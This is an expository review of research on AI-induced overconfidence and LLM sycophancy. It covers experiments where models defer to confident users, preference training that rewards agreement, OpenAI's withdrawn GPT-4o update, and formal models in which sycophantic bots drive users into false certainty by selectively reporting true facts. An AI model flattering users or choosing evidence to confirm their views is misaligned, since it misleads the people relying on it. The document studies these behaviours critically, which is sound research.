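Participants in the law school study thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, and so credited it with almost five extra right answers. The real gain was about 3.5, judging by an earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems alone. If anything, participants overestimated how much ChatGPT helped, but they missed how often it was wrong.

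The AI's effect on a single judgment is harder to notice. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university answer 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of sources. Everyone gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it. One group then answered again on their own, and a second answered again after consulting GPT-5.4. A third consulted it, then answered three short questions about their own reasons and the evidence behind the AI's advice before answering again.

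| | Alone | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before → after | 66.9 → 68.4 | 67.2 → 76.1 | 66.7 → 72.3 |
| Final answers right | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Same answer as ChatGPT when it was wrong | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

After each question, the students with ChatGPT rated how much it had influenced them. These ratings correlated only weakly with how often their answers matched its advice in the group without reflection (0.24), and more strongly in the reflection group (0.51). Ren concludes that students who used ChatGPT without reflection tended to underestimate their reliance on it. These students also showed more self-serving bias, crediting themselves for right answers and blaming the AI or the difficulty of the question for wrong ones.

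The conclusion that students underestimate the AI's influence is shaky. Ren put both measures on a common scale by expressing each student's score relative to the average of the two ChatGPT groups. This sets the average student at zero on both measures, so the comparison can show which group reported less influence for a given amount of agreement, but not whether students in general underestimate the influence. Because the two groups were equal in size, their gaps should also have cancelled out, but Ren reports a negative figure for both.

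Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. In the group without reflection, students' final answers reportedly matched ChatGPT's 59% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on about 34% of questions, and students gave the same wrong answer on 62% of those, or 21% of all answers. That leaves 38% where both were right. Students could also have been right on at most the 13% where ChatGPT was wrong and they answered differently, so their accuracy could not have exceeded about 51%, yet Ren reports 72.4%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or must measure something other than the paper's definition. The rise in confidence agrees with a separate experiment by Sun and colleagues, but the claims about awareness need a replication before anyone relies on them.

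### Is this the Dunning-Kruger effect?

Fernandes and colleagues found that the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able overrate themselves most, disappeared among people using AI. Press coverage often describes these findings as a form of the effect. Hudson, in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, goes further than the study and writes that the effect reversed, because AI-literate users were the most overconfident. But the study's result on the effect concerns skill at the problems, while its finding on AI literacy concerns knowledge of the tool.

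Their claim rests on a statistical model with three quantities: a person's skill, a bias that raises everyone's self-estimate, and noise in how well people know their own skill. If Φ is the function that turns a point on the normal curve into a proportion between 0 and 1, then

actual share right = Φ(skill)

estimated share right = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

When noise equals 1, bias shifts everyone's estimate upwards by the same amount on the skill scale. When noise is above 1, it also draws estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overrate themselves and strong ones may underrate themselves, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. For the earlier sample without AI, the model put bias at 0.23 and noise at 1.78. For the first study's ChatGPT users it put them at 0.45 and 1.01. Entering those values into the formula gives these self-estimates:

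| Actual share right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 69% | 66% | 83% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

Less skilled people overestimate their performance without AI and more skilled people underestimate it, but people at every skill level overestimate it when they use AI. Under this model, a team that relies on its strongest members to be modest about their work would lose that safeguard when they use AI.

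The raw scores look less clear-cut. In the first study, the weakest group of ChatGPT users overrated themselves by 4.5 problems and the strongest by 1.7. But nobody could claim more than 20 right answers, so the strongest had less room to overrate themselves, and the model accounts for that limit. Scores were also closer together with ChatGPT, which would make any effect of skill harder to detect. AI seems to have weakened the Dunning-Kruger pattern on this test, but it seems premature to say that it eliminated the pattern.

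Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that Dunning-Kruger is the wrong comparison. The original effect concerns how able people are and how able they believe they are. AI adds a third factor, the quality of what they produce, which can now improve even if their ability doesn't. Koch proposes that people judge themselves by this output, so their self-assessment rises with it while their understanding doesn't keep up. He calls this metacognitive decoupling. He offers no new data, but the second law school study fits his claim about self-assessment well, since scores and estimates rose by almost the same amount. His evidence for the gap between output and understanding is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand school students. Those who practised mathematics with a basic GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse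 in a later exam without the chatbot.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, did not find that AI users overrated their chances on a later test, as would be expected if people carried their inflated self-assessments over to new tasks. Participants predicted how many of six final-test questions they would get right, and on average all five groups predicted too few. The group that had AI without any added feedback or reward underestimated its score by 0.53 questions and the group without AI by 0.93, but the differences between the five groups were not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

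## How does a confident user change what the model says?

A confident user can make an AI's answer more agreeable or more certain. Suppose a manager of several shops writes, "I think maybe the competitor's price cut is why our sales fell. What should we do?" She could instead write, "I'm certain the competitor's price cut is why our sales fell. What should we do?" Both messages contain the same facts about her shops and differ only in how sure she sounds, so if the second gets a firmer reply, her confidence has influenced the AI.

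The model could respond to her certainty in three ways. It could change its answer to the price cut when it would otherwise have named something else. It could give the same answer with more stated confidence, say 90% instead of 70%. Or it could drop its caveats, such as a warning that it has no figures for individual shops.

Most experiments measure changed answers, which are the easiest to count, while *BASIL* measures stated confidence. Dropped caveats seem to have had the least attention, although *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that covers them. Under this definition, a reply is sycophantic if the user has expressed or implied a view, the reply moves towards that view, and the move makes the reply worse, for example by leaving out a needed caveat or overstating its certainty. The chatbot's reply to the manager could therefore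 be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true. The paper tried the definition on only 48 examples, so it can't show how often models drop caveats.

### How models learn to agree

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, distinguish adopting a user's false claim, overpraising a user's work, and excessively validating a user's judgments or moral views. They found no consistent evidence that these behaviours share a mechanism inside the model, so a model that resists false claims may still flatter users. The manager's case is closest to the first, though nobody in the conversation knows whether her claim is false.

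Preference training is the usual explanation for why models agree with confident users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and the reward models trained on their choices tend to score a response higher when it affirms the user's view. For example, a rater who already believes that price cuts explain falling sales will probably prefer an answer that confirms this. A model trained to maximise those scores learns to agree with users even when they are wrong. A similar process penalises hedging.

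In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics condemned the model for uncritically mirroring users' sentiments. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy.

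Preference training cannot be the only reason models agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) studied Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. On questions with no correct answer, larger models followed the user's opinion more often, and so did models with instruction training, which teaches a model from example answers and needs no preference ratings. All seven models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with wrong opinions at least 46.6% of the time, including three base models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia), which have had no preference training. A base model may be repeating an answer letter it has just read rather than deferring to the user, but preference training may then strengthen that existing tendency.

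### Does greater certainty bring more agreement?

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested wording much like the manager's two messages in *SWAY*. They used 1,500 items with no agreed right answer: moral dilemmas from Reddit, contested yes-or-no questions such as whether video games make children smarter, and pairs of answers from which the model had to pick the better one. They added a remark to each item, leaning one way or the other with low ("I think maybe"), medium or high ("I'm certain") commitment. The six models could reply only with a word or letter, so the experiment could detect changes in their answers but not in their stated confidence or caveats.

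The score compares how often a model gives a particular answer when the user leans towards it and when the user leans against it. For a yes-or-no question,

score = log₁₀ (share of "yes" when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" when the user leans towards no)

If a model answers yes 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from that leaning.

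On the moral dilemmas, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Models generally agreed more when the user expressed more commitment to an opinion. When the user made a plain statement, Mistral's score rose from 0.54 at low commitment to 0.68 at medium, then barely changed at high (0.70), so even a tentative opinion had most of the effect. When the user phrased the opinion as a command, every model's score rose with each increase in commitment.

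Claude Haiku 4.5 was one exception to this pattern. On the contested questions, it averaged −0.35 at high commitment, meaning it answered yes less than half as often when the user pushed for yes as when the user pushed for no. Confident users therefore still influenced its answers.

The largest scores exaggerate the effect. Mistral scored 5.97 when a user firmly told it which of two answers was better, which corresponds to a ratio of almost a million, from only 500 items. The full formula adds one millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, so Mistral would score 5.97 if it picked the first answer about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. That is a very strong influence, but the score is this large mostly because of the added constant.

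Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute scored whole replies in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version in 150 to 200 words. Two AI graders rated the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement and similar faults. The ratings combine several kinds of giving in to the user and do not measure stated confidence or count caveats.

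Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, or between three and four points out of 15. Part of this gap seems to come from the measure itself, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with excessively. The manager's message in the original example falls between the two types because she asked a question that contained her diagnosis.

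Dubois and colleagues also report that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty, from plain statements through "I believe" to "I am convinced". But a plain statement such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" sounds at least as certain as the same claim with "I believe" in front of it. Adding "I believe" attributes the view to a person. The step from "I believe" to "I am convinced" is a better test of certainty, and it made a difference of only 0.10 on the scale of their statistical model, compared with 0.86 for the step from statements to beliefs and about 3.5 for the step from questions to assertions. So the effect of certainty seems real but small, and whether users assert their view at all matters much more.

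The most direct evidence on the effect of stated confidence is a small test in *BASIL*. When the user wrote "I think", Llama 3.2 3B's estimate moved towards the user's view by 0.48 in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not). When the user wrote "pretty sure", it moved by 1.11. If the model started at 50% and the logarithms are natural, those shifts would bring its estimate to about 62% and 75%.

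More than half of that increase also appeared when the person who was "pretty sure" was a third party, so the model was partly responding to certainty in general. The model tested, with 3 billion parameters, is also much weaker than the chatbots most people use. The test shows that a user's certainty can raise a model's stated confidence, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in current systems.

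### Expertise, authority and past conversations

Users' stated qualifications had little effect on how often models agreed with them in a study by Wang and colleagues. The study tested seven models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, and the user always suggested a wrong answer. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is B", the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding that the user was a beginner, an intermediate or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model.

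To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked at how Llama 3.1 8B reached its answers. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would favour if processing stopped at a given layer. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to favour the right answer in the middle and later layers, but when the user gave an opinion, it favoured the user's answer from around layer 19. The model's internal patterns for beginners and professors largely overlapped, which would explain why claimed expertise made so little difference.

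In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that models were generally most likely to switch answers when the user cited an authority and least likely when the user's wording was neutral. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, questions on medicine, economics and business. After a model had chosen an answer, the user brought up a new option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose again. In the neutral version, the user told the model to consider the option. In the assertive version, the user wrote "I believe the correct answer is" followed by the option. In the authoritative version, the user said that the attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it.

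The two results are compatible. Wang's users vouched for themselves, while the authoritative message gave the judgment of someone else with relevant expertise. Most models in the second experiment were also much larger and may be better at using such information. Neither experiment varied how certain the user was, and both recorded only which answer the model chose.

A model can favour a user even when the user has expressed no certainty. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with or without material from a student's conversations, and had an AI judge check whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the student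 had revealed, increased uncritical replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

Some of the increase may have little to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it received a student's conversations, but also 15% more agreeable when it received synthetic conversations with no real user. Apparently, a long conversation can make some models more agreeable whatever it contains. A chatbot that remembers the manager from earlier chats may therefore favor her diagnosis before she says how sure she is.

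### When is it reasonable to agree?

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a model gives in to social pressure when it changes its answer because the user sounds certain but has supplied no new content. But a person's certainty can itself be evidence. Suppose a model, going by a manager's description alone, would put the probability that her diagnosis is right at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If managers say "I'm certain" twice as often when they are right as when they are wrong, her saying so should double the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If they say "I think maybe" equally often in both cases, that phrase should not change the odds.

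It can therefore be rational for the model to answer the manager's two messages differently, but the size of the change still matters. To justify 90%, managers would have to be certain 13.5 times as often when they are right as when they are wrong, which is a lot to expect of intuition about falling sales. Researchers can't tell from a changed answer alone whether the model gave the user's opinion appropriate weight or far too much.

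#### Comparing the user with a third party

*BASIL* uses a model's response to a third party's prediction as the baseline and counts only the extra response to the user as sycophancy. The table shows both shifts in log-odds. The last column converts the user's extra influence into a percentage for a model that would otherwise give 50%.

| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | From 50% to |
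|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

After the correction, the user still has extra influence on all six models, but in the two commercial ones it amounts to less than two percentage points. GPT-4o mini moved four times as far for the third party as it then did for the user.

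The baseline is not perfect. In *BASIL*, the models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, and the user had no special knowledge of these matters. The manager does know more about her shops than a stranger would, so giving her opinion extra weight would be reasonable, and the comparison would wrongly count that as deference. The comparison can also understate deference, because a user who mentions only one third party's opinion may seem to share it, and part of the baseline shift would then be deference too.

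*BASIL* also tests whether the user's opinion makes a model's probabilities less consistent with one another. It asks the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach after seeing the evidence. The user's opinion pushed the model's estimate further off when it was already above that figure, but usually brought it closer when it was below. Over all cases, sycophancy raised the average error in some models and lowered it in others. Any improvement was accidental, because the same push would have occurred if the model's estimate had already been too high.

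#### Separating deference from uncertainty

Guo and colleagues observe that someone who is unsure of an answer has more reason to change it. They asked most models each question 100 times and measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero if a model gives the same answer every time and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers. They then measured how often the models switched to the user's new, wrong option. The table gives the averages for the seven models.

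| Questions | All | Model always gave the same answer | Model's answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when unsure. In Llama 3.3 70B, the switching rate on economics questions rose from 7% to 77%. But leaving out the uncertain cases lowered the average rate by only two to three percentage points, so uncertainty accounts for little of the total switching.

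Guo and colleagues call the remainder "pure sycophancy", which seems too strong. These figures come from the neutral message, which only asked the model to consider another option and choose again, so the user expressed no belief for the model to defer to. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times would also be right to reconsider it. The remainder is a tendency to abandon a consistent answer with little reason, and some of that may be plain suggestibility.

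#### Deference to any source

Shapira and colleagues examined whether a claim influences a model more when it comes from the user than from another source. They tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions the models had already answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. They attributed the same claim to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. As in *BASIL*, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from the neutral third party. But they followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

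The models also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. Shapira and colleagues argue from this evidence that models defer to users as part of a general process of revising answers in response to the prompt. The process goes wrong when the model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

In one test, researchers told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false belief about equally often in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree only when there is someone to please. It is weaker evidence against preference training as the cause, because a habit learned from raters' approval could persist when no user is watching. In both cases, the researchers also told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed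 much of the incentive to please.

A model that resists users can also resist reliable sources. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 deferred less to users largely because it deferred less in general. The researchers also set to zero 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models. The models gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

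After these corrections, the user's opinion still has more influence than a stranger's, though only slightly more in the commercial models that *BASIL* tested. Most of the problem seems to be that models accept claims too readily from almost anyone. This makes little practical difference to the manager, because she is the only one making claims in her conversation.

Even a perfectly rational update by the chatbot can contribute to mutual reinforcement. The chatbot might raise its estimate from 40% to 57% only because the user sounds certain. If she then treats its answer as a second opinion and becomes more confident, she has counted her own view twice.

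## How could repeated exchange turn a weak belief into a firm one?

The manager can count her own view twice in a single exchange, and she can do so again with every later message if she reports her new confidence to the chatbot. Formal models that include both influences at once can show where this leads, but only what follows from their assumptions.

### One round of the conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built one such model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user is unsure about a yes-or-no question and discusses it with a bot. Take the manager's question, whether the price cut is the main cause of her falling sales. Suppose that it isn't, because the real cause is the broken checkout page, and that she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

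1. She voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure of the price cut, she blames it in 60% of rounds and rejects it in the other 40%.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts about the question. Each fact supports the price cut with probability 3/5 if the price cut is the cause and 2/5 if it isn't.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
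4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from there.

The sycophancy rate, the share of replies that are sycophantic, stays constant. The bot has no access to the right answer, and its sycophantic replies favor only the opinion the user voiced in that round. She reasons perfectly, except that she believes every reply is impartial.

A supporting fact is 1.5 times as likely if the price cut is the cause as if it isn't (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each supporting reply multiplies her odds by 1.5. Each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. Her confidence therefore depends only on how many more supporting than opposing replies she has had:

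| Net supporting replies | Confidence in the price cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 97% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Each reply has little effect and would not look suspicious on its own. The loop comes from the first step, because the surer she becomes, the more often she voices the theory and the more often a sycophantic bot supports it. If every reply is sycophantic, the chance of another supporting reply is 50% at the start, 60% after one net supporting reply and 77% after three. Chance therefore matters a lot early on. A calculation from these settings gives a user who happens to blame the price cut in the first round about a 75% chance of ending up certain of it.

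### Why true facts are enough

A bot that can invent facts can mislead someone who trusts it. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a truthful bot, which can only choose which of the two real facts to report. When the manager blames the price cut, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting her. Both oppose her with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the bot has a supporting fact to report in 64% of rounds. An impartial bot would report one in only 40% of rounds.

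The same selection also supports the correct answer. When she rejects the price cut, the truthful bot can back her in 84% of rounds, compared with 60% for an impartial one. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out and she hears support for the price cut 40% of the time, as she would from an impartial bot. Sycophancy works against her only once she leans towards the wrong answer. The table gives the point at which most replies support that answer for three sycophancy rates, calculated from the paper's settings.

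| Sycophancy rate | Bot that may invent facts | Truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 53% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

A manager who is 70% sure of the price cut is past this point with all three bots that invent facts, and just short of it with a truthful bot that always picks the more supportive fact. There is no such point with a truthful bot that is sycophantic less than about 42% of the time, because even a user certain of the wrong answer would hear more facts against it than for it. She could still be misled by chance for a while, but a long enough conversation would tend to correct her.

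### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This was rare with an impartial bot, though an unlucky run of facts can still cause it. The settings imply a rate of at most about 0.8% for that bot.

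With the inventing bot, the rate was already significantly higher at 10% sycophancy and reached 50% when every reply was sycophantic. At 100%, the replies contain no information about the truth, so half of the users become certain of the right answer and half of the wrong one. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found that at 80% sycophancy, 44.5% of users ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer.

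To separate sycophancy from plain error, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims as often as the other bot made sycophantic ones. Its errors did not depend on what the user had said, so her growing confidence could not bring her more support. Random errors still misled some users, but sycophantic ones misled significantly more at every rate above zero. A calculation from the same settings gives about 23% of users misled when all replies are random, compared with 50% when all are sycophantic, and the feedback loop accounts for the difference.

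The researchers then tried two remedies, the truthful bot and a warning to the user that the bot may be sycophantic. The warned user doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic, so she estimates the rate from the pattern of its replies while also trying to answer the original question.

| | Unwarned user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that may invent facts | More spirals than with an impartial bot from 10% sycophancy upwards | More spirals from 10% to 50%, with the rate declining from 60% |
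| Truthful bot | More spirals from 10% upwards, but fewer than with invented facts | More spirals from 20% upwards |

The warned user does best against the most blatant flattery, because she soon recognizes a bot that agrees with whatever she says. She then ignores it and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth either. A bot that selects which true facts to present misleads her more than one that invents facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

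Chandra and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly rational user who knows about sycophancy remains vulnerable. This is correct, but the risk appears much smaller for users who have been warned. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the paper's chart for warned users goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. In Konigsberg's shorter runs, fewer than 0.2% of warned users ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer.

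The warned user also probably isn't overconfident. She knows everything about how the bot works except its sycophancy rate, and she starts by treating every rate as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, she can reach 99% confidence in the wrong answer in at most about 1% of conversations, which is no more than good calibration allows. She is somewhat too sure with some bots and not sure enough with others. The model therefore gives a strong reason to worry about users who mistake a sycophantic bot for an impartial one, but a much weaker reason to worry about users who reason perfectly about its sycophancy.

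Real users are unlikely to manage that reasoning, which requires them to discount the bot's agreement and give extra weight to its disagreement by the right amounts. In the manager's case, she blames the price cut with 50% confidence, and the bot is truthful but always picks the more supportive fact. If the bot agrees, her confidence should rise to 57%, not 60%. If it disagrees, her confidence should fall to 31%, not 40%, because the bot must have found nothing in her favour. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it.

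### Examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths analyse a less extreme bot. It gives examples of the kind one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most supportive claim. Here too, the user trusts the examples.

Their main result is that such a bot leaves users' beliefs unchanged on average. To see why, suppose that the manager is 60% sure of the price cut and that the probabilities are the same as before. She voices the price cut 60% of the time, and the bot's example then supports it with probability 0.6. In the other 40% of cases she voices the alternative, and the example supports the price cut with probability 0.4. Altogether, she hears support 52% of the time, which raises her to 69.2%, and opposition 48% of the time, which lowers her to 50%. Her average belief after the round is

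0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%

exactly where she began. But any one user moves up or down, and after many rounds she is nearly certain of one answer or the other. It follows that if 100 managers start at 60%, about 60 end up nearly certain of the price cut and about 40 of the alternative, whatever the real cause. Their confidence rises to almost 100%, but as a group they are no more accurate than when they started.

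Chandra and colleagues' bot has a stronger effect when it is always sycophantic and free to invent facts. It then supports whatever the user says, so the average belief in this example would rise from 60% to 61.5% in a single round.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the guess without helping to distinguish it from the real rule.

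Each participant stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and then got a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After two new sequences, they gave a final hypothesis and rating. In one group, the chatbot was told to choose sequences that fitted the participant's hypothesis, and in another, ones that did not fit it, such as 2-8-14. A third group got random even numbers. In the default group, the chatbot ran the game with no instructions on choosing sequences.

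| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule.

The rise in the default group is small, but it is almost certainly overconfidence. Everyone gave a first rating after seeing only 2-4-6, so the groups should have started at about the same level. The random group's average fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. The default group therefore probably finished above 60 on average, although only about one in 17 of its members had found the rule.

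Batista and Griffiths infer from the similar results of the top two groups that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm people's hypotheses. The confidence figures support this inference better than the discovery rates do, because they counted discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 points, which is twice the default group's rate. Discovery rates also did not differ significantly between sequences that fitted the hypothesis and sequences that broke it. The clearest result is the gap between the default chatbot and random sequences. A random sequence can break several wrong assumptions at once, including the assumption that the numbers must increase, whereas 2-8-14 still increases in equal steps.

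The experiment covers part of the loop. People's guesses could influence which examples the chatbot gave them, and those examples changed their confidence. The experiment did not test whether surer people got more one-sided examples, and two sequences are too few to show a belief growing firmer over a long conversation. The puzzle was also abstract, with nothing at stake.

### Loops across many users

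Training can also create a feedback loop. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers train new models on what people then write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could fix a whole population in a false belief.

In their model, many users and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. Every user makes a new measurement in each round and combines it with the AI's estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all users. Users assume that the AI's estimate is independent of theirs, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back to them. The group settles on a false value if

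number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

where a weight of 1 means trusting another's estimate as much as one's own. With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 are enough. Above the threshold, new measurements don't save the group. They add evidence at a steady rate, whereas the repeated counting of old evidence grows exponentially, so random errors from the early rounds come to dominate.

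For one user and one AI, the condition is much harder to meet. In this model, the two weights must multiply to more than 1, so at least one party must give the other's estimate more weight than its own. If a user gives the AI's estimate twice the weight of her own, the AI must give hers more than half the weight of its own. The result for large groups is also less alarming than it looks, because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people may give each source less weight as the group grows.

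Their real-world evidence is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed after some model updates. But the results varied by model and measure, and over the whole period the range declined for one model family but not consistently for the other. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without becoming more confident in them.

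Konigsberg extends the loop more simply, by having the user in Chandra and colleagues' model talk to another person afterwards. After ten rounds, the listener's average confidence in the truth is 11.4 points lower if the user's bot was always sycophantic than if it was impartial. The drop is almost as large (9.8 points) when the user has been warned, which Konigsberg takes as evidence that vigilance protects the user but not others. A more innocent explanation is that a warned user who detects constant sycophancy stays near 50%, so she has nothing to tell her listener. The measure counts this missing information as "contagion", even though nobody has passed on a false belief.

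### What would an independent check change?

The user Chandra and colleagues describe learns about the world only from the bot, but most people also learn from colleagues, friends and their own observations. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) says that accounts of chatbot-related delusions share a concern about the lack of "epistemic friction", the resistance that other people normally provide.

Suppose an analyst who hasn't heard the manager's theory compares sales across her shops, and that his conclusion is right 90% of the time. If he finds that the price cut isn't the cause, her odds should be divided by nine. The effect depends heavily on when she hears from him:

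| Net supporting replies before the check | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 36% |
| 6 | 92% | 56% |
| 9 | 97% | 81% |
| 12 | 99% | 94% |

A check after four supporting replies leaves her 36% sure of the price cut. She then rejects it in most rounds, so the same sycophantic bot now mostly supports the right answer. After twelve supporting replies, the same check result leaves her 94% sure of the wrong answer, and the bot continues to support it. A check every few rounds could therefore stop a loop that the same check would barely affect later.

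The check also has to be reliable. If it were no more reliable than one of the bot's facts, a contrary result would cancel only one supporting reply and lower her confidence from 84% to 77%. Even a good check can be wrong. In one case in ten, the analyst would wrongly blame the price cut and raise her confidence from 84% to 98%.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a similar threshold in a model where belief changes continuously. If the user has no initial leaning, it comes down to

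speed of change in H = aH − 2r sinh(H) − e

where H is the log-odds of the false belief. The number a is the strength of the loop, which is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her liking for flattery. Her own scepticism, r, pulls her back towards 50%, and e is the push from outside evidence. The function sinh(H) is close to H near zero but grows much faster, so scepticism eventually catches up with the loop. Without outside evidence, her belief returns to 50% if a is less than 2r. If a is greater, it moves away from 50% and settles at a firm belief on one side.

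With r at 0.5 and a at 2, confidence in the false belief settles at about 90%. Steady outside evidence with e at 0.5 lowers it only to 87%. Once e exceeds about 0.90, the false belief is no longer self-sustaining, and confidence in it falls to about 8%. These values are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how evidence could seem to have no effect until there is enough of it.

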